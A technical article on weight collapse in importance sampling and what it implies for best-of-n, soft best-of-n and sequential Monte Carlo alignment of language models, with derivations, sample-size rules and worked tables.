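# Weight collapse and the limits of best-of-n, reweighting and resampling in language model alignment

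## Steering a model by choosing among its outputs

Weight collapse, also known as weight degeneracy, is a failure of sampling methods in which one sample gets nearly all the weight, making a large batch about as useful as a single draw. Statisticians encounter it when they reweight samples from one distribution to represent another. It matters for language models because many methods of alignment (making a model's outputs fit what people want) work in the same way. Without changing the model, they draw several outputs, score them, and then pick, reweight or resample by score.

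The alternative is to train the model on the scores by reinforcement learning, but this requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Choosing among outputs requires only the outputs and their scores, and the user can change the strength of the selection for each request. The drawback is that the model must generate many outputs per request.

### The target

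The base model is the language model that generates the candidates. For a fixed prompt, it assigns a probability p(y) to every possible output y. It generates y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so p(y) is a product of T conditional probabilities, where T is the number of tokens in y. The reward model assigns each finished output a number r(y). It is usually a second language model trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and it approximates those judgements imperfectly.

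Maximising r alone would put all the probability on the single top-scoring output, however odd a text that is. The usual remedy is to charge for moving away from the base model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. KL-penalised reward maximisation looks for the distribution q that maximises

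E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p),

where E_q denotes an average under q and β is the price of departure. Write λ = 1/β, let Z be the average of exp(λr(y)) under the base model, and define

p_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z.

Substituting p(y) = Z p_λ(y) exp(−λr(y)) into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(q‖p_λ). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q = p_λ, so the solution is the tilted distribution p_λ. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) give essentially this proof in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*.

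Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, maximise expected reward under a hard limit, KL(q‖p) ≤ Δ, instead of penalising the divergence. The unique solution is again a tilted distribution, with λ set so that the divergence equals Δ. They also prove that any method that keeps to the same limit and comes within ε of the best possible expected reward must lie within λε of the tilted distribution in KL divergence. The tilted distribution is therefore a fair benchmark even for methods that were not designed around it.

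The number λ is the reward strength. At λ = 0 the target is the base model, and as λ grows the target concentrates on the top-scoring output. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) blended an aligned and an unaligned version of Zephyr-7b to imitate different reward strengths without retraining, then asked the blends how to make a fake credit card. With no reward, the blend gave steps. At the strength used in training, it advised against the idea, and at ten times that strength the warnings began to lose coherence.

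The target is hard to sample from because Z sums over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Bayesian statisticians face the same problem, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as the prior, exp(λr(y)) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. The standard Bayesian tools for sampling from posteriors therefore apply here too.

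### Weighting, picking and resampling

The simplest such tool is importance sampling. Draw n outputs from the base model, and give each an importance weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Here that ratio is exp(λr(y))/Z. The base model's own probabilities have cancelled, which is why the method works on a model that reveals only its text. Z is still unknown, but it is the same for every output and drops out on dividing by the total:

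w_i = exp(λr(y_i)) / (exp(λr(y_1)) + … + exp(λr(y_n))).

These self-normalised weights add up to one. The weighted average of any quantity over the batch estimates its average under the target, with a bias that goes to zero as n grows.

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and returns one at random, choosing output i with probability w_i. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method under that name, but uses λ for a temperature, the inverse of the reward strength that λ denotes here. At λ = 0, soft best-of-n reproduces the base model for any n. For any fixed λ and a bounded reward, its output distribution tends to the tilted distribution as n grows.

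Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. This is the limit of very large λ at fixed n, so there is no λ to set. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used methods of its kind. n alone determines both the computation needed and how far the result moves from the base model, a distance that grows no faster than log n in KL divergence. Best-of-n multiplies the density of outputs with reward r by nF(r)^(n−1), where F(r) is the share of base-model outputs that score below r, whereas tilting multiplies it by exp(λr)/Z. The two agree only if F rises exponentially up to a maximum reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) identifies this case, in which the divergence between the two is zero. If F(r) is proportional to exp(cr), best-of-n matches the tilted distribution with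 λ = c(n − 1).

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) chooses among outputs before they are finished. It extends n partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. After some or all of the steps, it weights the particles, draws n new ones from them with replacement and in proportion to weight, and resets the weights to equal. This tends to copy promising partial outputs and drop poor ones. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) show that the ideal weight for a partial output is proportional to the average of exp(λr) over the base model's possible completions of it. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so in practice a learned model estimates it, usually a process reward model for reasoning tasks. Even with rough estimates, the final particles approximate the tilted distribution as n grows, provided the final weights correct for earlier errors.

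### Effective sample size

Equal weights mean that every sample counts. If one weight is close to one, the other n − 1 samples were wasted. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / (w_1² + … + w_n²),

which equals n when all the weights are 1/n and 1 when a single sample has everything. The idea behind it, as *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) sets out, is a comparison of variances: how many independent draws from the target itself would give an estimate as precise as the weighted batch? The formula is an approximation to that ratio.

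Suppose the base model produces four outputs with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. At λ = 1, their unnormalised weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which sum to 31.19. The best output gets 20.09/31.19, or 64%, of the weight. The squares of the normalised weights sum to 0.479, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 1/0.479, or about 2.09.

| λ | Weight, reward 0 | Weight, reward 1 | Weight, reward 2 | Weight, reward 3 | ESS |
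|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.276 | 0.455 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 | 1.10 |

Only differences in reward matter here. Adding 10 to all four rewards changes nothing, while doubling them has the same effect as doubling λ.

At λ = 3, soft best-of-n returns the top output 95% of the time, so it is almost the same as best-of-n. That is fine for a user who only wants the best of these four outputs, but it is a failure if the output is supposed to be a draw from the tilted distribution. If the base model can also write outputs with a reward of 5, the tilted distribution raises their probability 403 times more than that of an output with a reward of 3. The four samples probably don't include one of these outputs, and the weights can only divide probability among the outputs in the batch.

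Practitioners monitor the ESS while a sampler runs. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, ran SMC with ten particles and resampled whenever the ESS fell below nine. The ESS is a rough measure of accuracy because it depends only on the weights, not on the quantity being estimated. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) therefore warns that the ESS does not determine how accurate importance sampling will be for any particular quantity.

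### Distance from the base model

The ESS belongs to one batch. Behind it stands a property of the target and the base model, which two closely related numbers express. The chi-square divergence is the average of (p_λ(y)/p(y) − 1)² under the base model. Coverage, written C below, is the average of p_λ(y)/p(y) under the target. Expanding the square shows that C is one plus the chi-square divergence, and for the tilted distribution it comes to

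C = E_p[exp(2λr)] / (E_p[exp(λr)])².

Despite the name, a large value is bad: it means that the base model seldom produces what the target favours.

Definitions of the chi-square divergence differ by a factor of two. The one above is standard in statistics. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) multiplies it by one half, so coverage there equals one plus twice the divergence. The 2025 paper on best-of-n by Huang, Block and colleagues uses the same convention. Coverage has the same meaning in both papers, so it is safer to compare than the divergence.

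ESS/n is the square of the batch average of exp(λr), divided by the batch average of exp(2λr). By the law of large numbers, each average tends to its expected value under the base model as n grows, so ESS/n tends to 1/C, as Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*. If the base model could write only the four outputs in the example, each with probability one quarter, the coverage C would be 1.29, 1.92 and 3.62 at the three reward strengths, exactly 4 divided by the ESS in the table.

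The KL divergence also measures distance, but it averages the logarithm of the ratio and so gives less weight to the rare outputs with very large ratios that dominate coverage. In general, exp(KL) ≤ C, a relation that *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) uses to choose a distribution to sample from. In the four-output case at λ = 3, the two sides are 3.25 and 3.62. *Importance Sampling* (2015) concludes that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the chi-square divergence but exponentially with the KL divergence.

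Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that, for any quantity with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the weighted estimate is at most 4C/n, so n well above C is enough for an accurate estimate. They also construct a quantity that a batch much smaller than C will probably get wrong, because the batch almost always misses a set of outputs that the target favours.

A small example shows the mechanism and why the limit for the ESS needs a large n. Suppose the base model writes an ordinary answer, with weight 1, 999 times in 1,000, and an excellent answer, with weight 1,000, once in 1,000. The target then gives the excellent answer about half of the probability, and the coverage C is about 250. About nine times out of ten, a batch of 100 contains no excellent answer. All its weights are then equal, so the ESS is 100, the maximum, even though the batch misses half of the target. If the batch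 contains one excellent answer, the ESS drops to 1.2. A low ESS is therefore a reliable warning, but a high ESS is reassuring only if n is already large compared with C.

Coverage also determines the error bound for soft best-of-n, which is used to produce one good output rather than estimate an average. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the KL divergence from the target to the method's output distribution by log(1 + (C − 1)/n), and proves that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. In the case just described, the bound is 1.25 at n = 100 and falls below 0.1 at n = 2,500.

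As λ grows without limit, the target shrinks to the single best output, and C rises to one over the base model's probability of generating it. For a text of T tokens, that probability is a product of T factors, few of which are close to one if the text is at all unusual. How large n must be as λ or T grows therefore depends on how fast coverage grows. It may also depend on the method, since a sampler can move from the base model to the target in several steps or weight outputs before they are complete.

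## Why importance weights collapse in high dimension

The theory of weight collapse comes from weather forecasting. A forecasting centre runs its model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points. Each run produces a predicted state, a list of numbers for quantities such as temperature and wind at many places. When new satellite and radar measurements arrive, a particle filter (SMC applied to a system that changes over time) weights each prediction by its likelihood, the probability of those measurements if the prediction were correct. The target is the posterior distribution of the state given the measurements. In alignment, the predictions correspond to a base model's outputs and the likelihood to exp(λr).

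In models of the ocean and atmosphere, particle filters often collapsed onto a single prediction after a few rounds of measurements, and sometimes after one. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, explained this collapse by analysing a single round of weighting, so their result does not depend on errors that build up over time.

### The gap between the two largest weights

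Suppose there are d measurements with independent errors. The likelihood is then a product of d factors, and the log-weight of a prediction is a sum of d terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum is roughly normal:

log w_i ≈ constant + τZ_i,

where Z_i is a standard normal draw and the log-weight spread τ grows in proportion to √d. The constant is the same for every prediction, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. The second-largest weight divided by the largest is therefore about exp(−τ × gap), where the gap is the distance between the two largest of n standard normal draws.

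That gap is small, but it shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. In their review *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) use extreme value theory to estimate it at about 1/√(2 log n), which is 0.27 for a thousand draws and 0.19 for a million. At τ = 10, the runner-up has 7% as much weight as the leader with a thousand draws and 15% with a million, so a thousand times more computation barely helps.

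On average, all the weights other than the largest add up to about √(2 log n)/τ times the largest. When this ratio is close to zero, the largest normalised weight is close to one. Collapse therefore occurs when log n is small compared with τ², which is proportional to d. If d doubles, log n must also double to keep the ratio the same, so a batch of 1,000 must grow to 1,000,000.

### What the proofs cover

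The weak point of this argument is the normal approximation. The central limit theorem is less accurate in the tails of a distribution than near the centre, and the largest weights come from the tails. For sums of independent terms under fairly general conditions, the approximation holds out to about d^(1/6) standard deviations. The largest of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations out, so the approximation covers it if log n is small compared with d^(1/3). This is the condition in the general theorem of Bengtsson and colleagues, in which the top weight tends to one if log n/d^(1/3) tends to zero.

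Bickel, Li and Bengtsson state, without giving details, that when predictions and measurement errors are both Gaussian, collapse needs only (log n)/d to tend to zero. Their proof in a second paper, *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008), assumes slightly more, namely that (log n × log d)/d tends to zero. The extra factor of log d arises because the most extreme of d Gaussian measurements grows like √(log d), and a few extreme measurements can make the normal approximation inaccurate.

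In the Gaussian case, a batch avoids collapse if its size n grows faster than every exponential in d, meaning that (log n)/d tends to infinity. The weighted average of any bounded quantity then tends to its true value. Growth as any fixed power of d is too slow to prevent collapse. The two results don't cover the case where log n is proportional to d, in which the constant of proportionality matters.

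### A simulation, and an attempted remedy

Bengtsson and colleagues also simulated the simplest Gaussian case, in which every coordinate of the state and every measurement error is a standard normal draw. They used 10, 50 and 100 dimensions and set the sample sizes by n = d^2.5, which gives 316, about 17,700 and 100,000. They ran each of the nine combinations 400 times and recorded the largest weight. The largest weight moved towards one as the dimension rose, both when the sample size was fixed and when it grew with the dimension, from 316 draws in 10 dimensions to 100,000 in 100.

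In 100 dimensions, the squared distance between a prediction and the measurements averages 300, with a standard deviation of about 32. For states drawn from the posterior, the average is 100, which is more than six standard deviations below the average for predictions. All the predictions in the batch are therefore far from the posterior, and the one with the highest weight is only the closest of them.

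An earlier proposal for ocean models assumed heavy-tailed measurement errors. The penalty for a mismatch grows with its square under Gaussian errors, but only with its logarithm under Cauchy errors, which produce extreme values far more often. A single bad coordinate therefore lowers the weight much less under Cauchy errors. But if the errors are independent, the log-weight is still a sum of d terms with finite variance, so its spread grows as √d. The general theorem covers this case. In simulations with up to 400 dimensions and 3.2 million draws, the largest weight again moved towards one, though more slowly than with Gaussian errors.

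Collapse was slower still when all the coordinates shared one Cauchy scale factor, because the noise is then occasionally enormous in every coordinate at once. When this happens, the measurements carry little information, so the weights stay closer to equal. A heuristic calculation indicates that these weights also collapse eventually.

Flattening the weights by raising every likelihood to a fixed power between zero and one does not prevent collapse in high dimension either, as Bickel and colleagues point out. A power of one half, for example, halves τ, but τ still grows as √d. They also conjecture that moving to the target through a series of intermediate distributions would take too many steps to be practical in very large systems.

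### The dimension that counts

In all these examples d stands in for τ², the variance of the log-weights. The two can come apart. In *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us*, Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015) restate a 2008 result of Snyder and colleagues that uses the variance directly. In a linear Gaussian system, rotate the coordinates so that the directions are independent, and measure each direction in units of its measurement error. Let v_j be the variance of the predictions in direction j and y_j the measurement. Then

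τ² = Σ_j (v_j²/2 + v_j y_j²),

and if this sum grows without limit, the weights collapse whenever log n/τ² tends to zero. A direction in which the predictions hardly differ, compared with the error of the measurement, adds almost nothing. In the simulation above, every v_j is 1 and y_j² averages 2, so τ² is about 2.5d. At d = 100, τ is about 16.

Bickel and colleagues define the effective dimension as the sum of the v_j. They show that the weights do not collapse if this sum stays finite as the number of directions grows. If v_j = 1/j, the sum grows without limit, but only logarithmically, so a million directions have an effective dimension of about 14, compared with a million if every v_j = 1.

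Other authors define effective dimension differently, for example from the squares of the v_j. According to Morzfeld and colleagues, none of these quantities is really a dimension, and "effective variance" would describe them better. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, attributes the whole difficulty to the distance between the target and the sampling distribution. High dimension is harmful only because this distance tends to grow as coordinates are added, and weights can collapse even in one dimension if the distance is large. For example, if the base distribution is a standard normal and the target is the same curve shifted by m, then τ is exactly m, and a large shift makes the weights collapse just as a large number of measurements does.

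The distinction helps little for weather models, which have hundreds of millions of state variables and millions of measurements. Morzfeld and colleagues argue that every version of the effective dimension is large for these models. Forecasters still manage with 50 to a few hundred runs because they use the ensemble Kalman filter, which shifts each prediction towards the measurements instead of weighting it. They also use localization, which limits the influence of each measurement to its neighbourhood. Importance weights attached to the shifted predictions would still collapse.

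Localization works because a measurement in one region gives little information about the weather far away, so the update splits into many low-dimensional problems. Fearnhead and Künsch describe particle filters that resample each region separately, but neighbouring regions may then no longer fit together at the boundary. A reward model that gives one score to a whole text provides no such division into regions.

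### How many samples are enough

The collapse theorems show when a batch is far too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient. Here KL is the KL divergence, the average of log ρ(Y) for Y drawn from the target, where ρ(y) is the target probability of y divided by its base probability. Their result does not assume Gaussian distributions or a notion of dimension.

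The precise theorem has two halves. Let f be the quantity to be estimated, let ‖f‖ be its root mean square under the target, and let t be a positive number. If n = exp(KL + t), the average absolute error of the importance sampling estimate is at most

‖f‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ρ(Y) > KL + t/2)).

If n = exp(KL − t), consider the average of ρ over the batch, whose expected value is exactly one. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that this average reaches even 1 − δ is at most

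e^(−t/2) + P(log ρ(Y) ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The second half has a short proof. Since ρ averages one under the base distribution, it exceeds any level a on a single draw with probability at most 1/a. For a = exp(KL − t/2), the chance that ρ exceeds a on any of n = exp(KL − t) draws is at most n/a = e^(−t/2). But if log ρ(Y) is usually close to its mean, ρ exceeds a on almost all outputs from the target. The batch is therefore unlikely to contain any of the outputs that the target typically produces. A companion theorem extends both halves to self-normalised weights, which soft best-of-n uses.

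Both bounds contain a tail probability, and the rule holds only if both probabilities are small. This requirement, called the tail condition, means that log ρ(Y) must stay close to its mean under the target. Systems made of many weakly dependent parts usually satisfy it, because the mean grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the fluctuations grow only as the square root of that number.

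The cut-off in the sample size n is sharp only on a logarithmic scale, as an example with coin flips shows. Suppose the base distribution is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2, so exp(KL) is about 3,700. The standard deviation of log ρ(Y) is 3.9, which corresponds to a factor of about 50 in n. For 1,000 flips, the divergence is 82 and the standard deviation is 12. The zone of uncertainty around the cut-off therefore shrinks from nearly half of log n to 15%, even though the corresponding factor in n grows from about 50 to more than 200,000.

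Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a version for exponentially tilted targets, which include the tilted distribution. For these targets, the divergence and the size of the fluctuations both follow from log Z and its derivatives. They also connect the rule to collapse for large systems of this kind. Under conditions that exclude abrupt changes between base and target, the expected top weight shrinks exponentially with system size if n is above the cut-off, but not if n is below it.

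The rule settles the case of the Gaussian simulation, which the earlier theorems left open. For typical measurements, the KL divergence is (d/2) log 2, so n must be about 2^(d/2). The table compares this with the number of draws in the simulation and with the coverage C, which is one plus the chi-square divergence.

| Dimension d | Draws in the simulation | exp(KL) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 32 | 118 |
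| 50 | about 17,700 | 3.4 × 10^7 | 2.3 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 5.3 × 10^20 |

In 10 dimensions, 316 draws were sufficient by either measure. In 100 dimensions, 100,000 draws were too few by a factor of ten billion.

### KL divergence or chi-square

The last two columns of the table differ by a factor of almost 500,000 at d = 100, so the choice between them matters. C controls the mean squared error, which rare batches with very large errors can dominate even if nearly every batch gives a good answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore regard the variance as a poor guide to sample size, since it often implies far more samples than good performance requires. In the example with 100 coin flips, C is about 2.8 million, compared with 3,700 for exp(KL).

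Sanz-Alonso derives lower bounds of both kinds from the fact that the weights of n samples can differ from equal weights by at most log n in KL divergence and n − 1 in chi-square divergence. Both maxima occur when one sample has all the weight. If the target is further from the base distribution than these limits, n samples cannot represent it. With n below the KL bound, there is at least an even chance that the batch gives a bad estimate of either the total weight or the average of log ρ. With n below the chi-square bound, the same holds for the total weight or the average of ρ itself, which is much harder to estimate because ρ is occasionally huge. For a bounded quantity, such as the share of outputs with some property, the relevant sample size is exp(KL) as long as the tail condition holds. The chi-square criterion is the right one for quantities that can be as extreme as the weights.

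One of his examples shows how hard it is to estimate the chi-square divergence by simulation. For a normal distribution shifted by 3.5, the KL bound is 217 samples. He estimated the chi-square divergence from 100 million draws, which gave a bound of about 10,000, but the exact divergence, e^12.25 − 1, gives about 170,000. The simulation missed the part of the divergence that comes from draws near 7, because 100 million standard normal draws almost never include one.

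### When exp(KL) samples are too few

The tail condition can fail badly. The base model in the earlier example writes an excellent answer once in 1,000 times. If the target gives excellent answers half of the probability, the KL divergence is 2.76 and exp(KL) is about 16, but a batch of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing an excellent answer. The rule fails because log ρ(Y) is 6.2 for an excellent answer and −0.7 for an ordinary one, so it is never near its mean of 2.76.

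Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found a condition that needs no assumption about tails. They study estimates of small probabilities in a sequence of problems that may become harder as n grows, for example because the dimension rises. The ratio of the estimate to the true value tends to one if and only if ρ(Y)/n tends to zero in probability, where Y is drawn from the target (here the distribution conditional on the rare event). So n must be much larger than the density ratio of almost everything the target produces. For the excellent answers that ratio is about 500, which is already about twice the square of exp(KL), and the batch must contain several times 500 outputs.

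Their condition also corrects the rule in ordinary cases. Suppose log ρ(Y) fluctuates around its mean with a typical size s that grows, and these fluctuations have no upper limit in units of s, as with a normal distribution. Then a batch many times larger than exp(KL) can still fail, because the estimate is consistent only if log n exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that grows faster than s. In the Gaussian simulation at d = 100, s is about 6, and a batch of ten times exp(KL) puts log n only 2.3 above the KL divergence, well within the fluctuations.

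A cruder condition, that log n grows faster than the KL divergence, is always sufficient. Only unusually high values of ρ can cause problems. Beh and colleagues show that the negative part of log ρ(Y) averages at most one under the target, so large negative values cannot offset large positive ones enough to keep the KL divergence moderate.

In some problems the choice of criterion makes little difference. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) examines rare events in systems driven by weak random noise. The standard method shifts the sampling distribution towards the most likely way for the event to happen. As the noise strength ε falls, its relative error for a fixed number of samples still grows like ε^(−1/4), so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows like ε^(−1/2). An analysis based on the KL divergence gives the same rate, with different constants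 and weaker assumptions.

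## How fast effective samples fall with reward strength and output length

Applying the exp(KL) rule to a language model requires the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the base model. This divergence depends only on λ and the distribution of rewards among the base model's outputs. If the rewards for a given prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL divergence and the coverage C both have short derivations.

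### Formulas for a normal reward

For normal rewards, the average of exp(λr) is Z = exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2). Multiplying the normal curve by exp(λr) and dividing by Z moves it up by λσ² without changing its width, so the target's average reward is μ + λσ². The logarithm of the density ratio is λr − log Z, and its average under the target is

KL = λ(μ + λσ²) − (λμ + λ²σ²/2) = λ²σ²/2.

Coverage also needs the average of exp(2λr), which is exp(2λμ + 2λ²σ²). Dividing this by Z² gives

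C = exp(λ²σ²), and therefore ESS/n ≈ exp(−λ²σ²) for large n.

Both results depend on λ and σ only through the log-weight spread τ = λσ. The KL divergence is τ²/2, and C is exp(τ²), or exp(2·KL). The ESS falls abruptly as the reward strength rises because the exponent in C grows with the square of λ. With σ = 1, the ESS is 37% of n at λ = 1, 1.8% at λ = 2 and 0.01% at λ = 3.

Tilting raises the average reward by τ standard deviations. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that when rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ√(2·KL) for a given KL divergence. The gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0, and t = √(2·KL)/σ minimizes this bound. The tilted distribution achieves this maximum gain. By the exp(KL) rule, an average gain of three standard deviations therefore takes about 90 samples, four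 takes about 3,000 and five takes about 270,000.

### Why there are two sample sizes

exp(KL) and exp(2·KL) differ because they come from different regions of the reward distribution. A typical output of the target scores τ standard deviations above the base model's mean. The chance that a base-model output scores that high is roughly exp(−τ²/2), so reaching the target region takes about exp(KL) draws. This estimate is rough. At τ = 4, exp(KL) is about 3,000, but only one base-model output in 32,000 reaches the target's average reward.

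The variance of the weights depends on much rarer outputs. C is the average of the squared density ratio under the base model, and the largest contributions to it come from outputs around 2τ standard deviations above the mean, twice as far out as the target. Such outputs have a probability of roughly exp(−2τ²) and a density ratio of about exp(3τ²/2), so they contribute about exp(−2τ²) · exp(3τ²) = exp(τ²), which is all of C. A batch of exp(KL) samples rarely contains one of these outputs, but its error is very large when it does, so low variance requires well over exp(2·KL) samples.

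For the same reason, exp(−τ²) poorly predicts the ESS of a small batch. At τ = 3 and n = 1,000, the formula gives an ESS of 0.12, although the ESS cannot fall below one. The formula is accurate only when the batch is large enough to include outputs 2τ standard deviations above the mean. At τ = 2, this requires tens of thousands of samples, and smaller batches usually have a higher ESS than the formula predicts.

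### Rewards that add up over the text

Output length affects these numbers only through τ, so its effect depends on how the reward model computes the score. Suppose the reward is a sum of T independent contributions, one per step, each with standard deviation s on the log-weight scale. Then τ² = s²T and the KL divergence is s²T/2, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length.

The table uses s = 0.2, so a step one standard deviation better than average raises the weight by only 22%. The last column gives how many base-model outputs it takes, on average, to get one that reaches the target's average reward.

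| T | τ | KL | exp(KL) | exp(2·KL) | Base outputs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2 | 7 | 55 | 44 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 8 | 3,000 | 9 × 10^6 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 20 | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^9 |

Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion without assuming a normally distributed reward. If the base model draws its tokens independently and the reward is a sum over tokens, the tilted distribution also draws tokens independently. For an output of T tokens, its KL divergence from the base model is Tδ, where δ is the divergence per token, and best-of-n needs n = exp(Tδ) to match its average reward. In their example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and δ = 0.11, ten tokens require an n of about 3. By the same formula, 100 tokens require about 60,000, and 1,000 tokens require about 6 × 10^47.

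Tokens in real text depend on one another, but the required n still grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to Markov chains, where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum over neighbouring positions. The required n is again exp(Tδ). Positive correlation between steps increases the required n. If neighbouring reward contributions have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, τ² is about three times as large as for independent steps. At T = 400, the KL divergence then rises from 8 to about 24.

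Variation in output length also adds to the spread of the log-weights. If each step adds 0.05 to the log-weight on average, and outputs average 400 steps with a standard deviation of 80, differences in length alone contribute a spread of 0.05 × 80 = 4. This doubles the KL divergence in the middle row of the table from 8 to 16. If the standard deviation of length is a fixed percentage of the mean, this part of τ² grows as T². The weights also favour long outputs simply because they are long.

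Lowering λ in proportion to 1/√T keeps τ constant, but the target then improves less per step. By the exp(KL) rule, a batch of 1,000 can support a τ of about 3.7. That is an average improvement of 0.19 standard deviations per step over 400 steps, or 0.12 over 1,000 steps.

Some scores used in practice do add up over tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, and the trained model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports large negative scores for DPO models because they sum log-probabilities over the whole output. *LaSeR* (2025) tracks a related score, a log-ratio between two models, through 32 attempts at a competition mathematics problem, and the running total rises with the number of tokens. Rewards for particular attributes and penalties for repetition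 also work token by token. Log-weights are also sums over tokens when the target is a power of the base model's distribution, or when training reweights outputs from an older version of a model.

### One score for the whole output

Most reward models instead read the whole output and return a single number. In those of Aouad and colleagues, which are typical, a language model reads the prompt and answer, and a linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a judge prefers the first answer to the second. A difference of 3 therefore means that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer with a probability of about 95%, whether the answers have 50 tokens or 5,000.

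Nothing in this construction makes σ grow with T. If σ stays the same, so do τ, the KL divergence and the ESS, and longer outputs only take more computation to generate. Ordinary reward models resemble this case far more than the additive one. The evidence for this is mainly how they compute their scores, since direct measurements of σ against output length are scarce. Longer answers may differ more in quality, which would raise σ somewhat.

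For these models, differences in reward scale between models and between prompts are a more immediate problem. *RewardBench* found that reward models' scores are usually not close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop drawing samples, found that the mean and variance of the rewards differ from prompt to prompt. At λ = 2, the ESS is 37% of n if σ = 0.5, but one ten-millionth of n if σ = 2. A reward strength that works well for one prompt can therefore make the weights collapse for another.

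If all rewards lie within a range of width R, their standard deviation is at most R/2 under the base model and every tilted version of it. The KL divergence is therefore at most λ²R²/8 and C is at most exp(λ²R²/4), which match the formulas for normally distributed rewards with σ = R/2. Neither bound depends on T. Huang and colleagues assume a bounded reward of this kind in their analysis of best-of-n.

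### How close real rewards are to normal

Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, examined the reward distributions for individual prompts across 12 pairs of language and reward models. The distributions were smooth and had only a few peaks, but some were skewed. *BEACON* found that rewards were roughly normally distributed for many prompts, though some prompts had a group of unusually low scores.

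Low outliers make the normal formula overestimate the number of samples needed, because they inflate σ but have almost no weight under the target. Suppose 95% of outputs have normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% have the same spread but average 10 points lower. The overall σ is 2.4, so the formula predicts a KL divergence of 11.5 at λ = 2, or about 100,000 samples. The true divergence is 2.05, or about eight samples.

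Aouad and colleagues found milder departures in the same direction. They scored 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and measured a skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, meaning that the lower tail was longer than the upper one. The most skewed prompt also had an excess kurtosis of 1.19, a sign of heavier tails than normal. For small τ, skewness γ and excess kurtosis κ change the KL divergence to approximately

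τ²/2 + γτ³/3 + κτ⁴/8.

For that prompt at τ = 0.5, the correction lowers the divergence from 0.125 to 0.103. At large τ, the expansion is no longer useful, and the result depends almost entirely on the upper tail.

The upper tail of the reward distribution may be closer to normal than the rest. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each reward distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. They therefore estimate μ and σ from the highest rewards alone, which is also the right way to predict the effect of a large λ.

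The calculation is different when rewards form two separate clusters. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) scored 1,024 answers to each of nine school mathematics problems and found two roughly normal clusters for each. If the upper cluster contains a share q of the outputs, moving the target into it multiplies the number of samples needed by about 1/q. The effect of further increases in λ then follows the normal formula with that cluster's σ.

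But the upper cluster may not keep the larger share. Tilting multiplies the share of a cluster with mean m and standard deviation v by exp(λm + λ²v²/2), apart from a common constant. For large enough λ, the wider cluster therefore has the larger share even if its mean is lower. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance.

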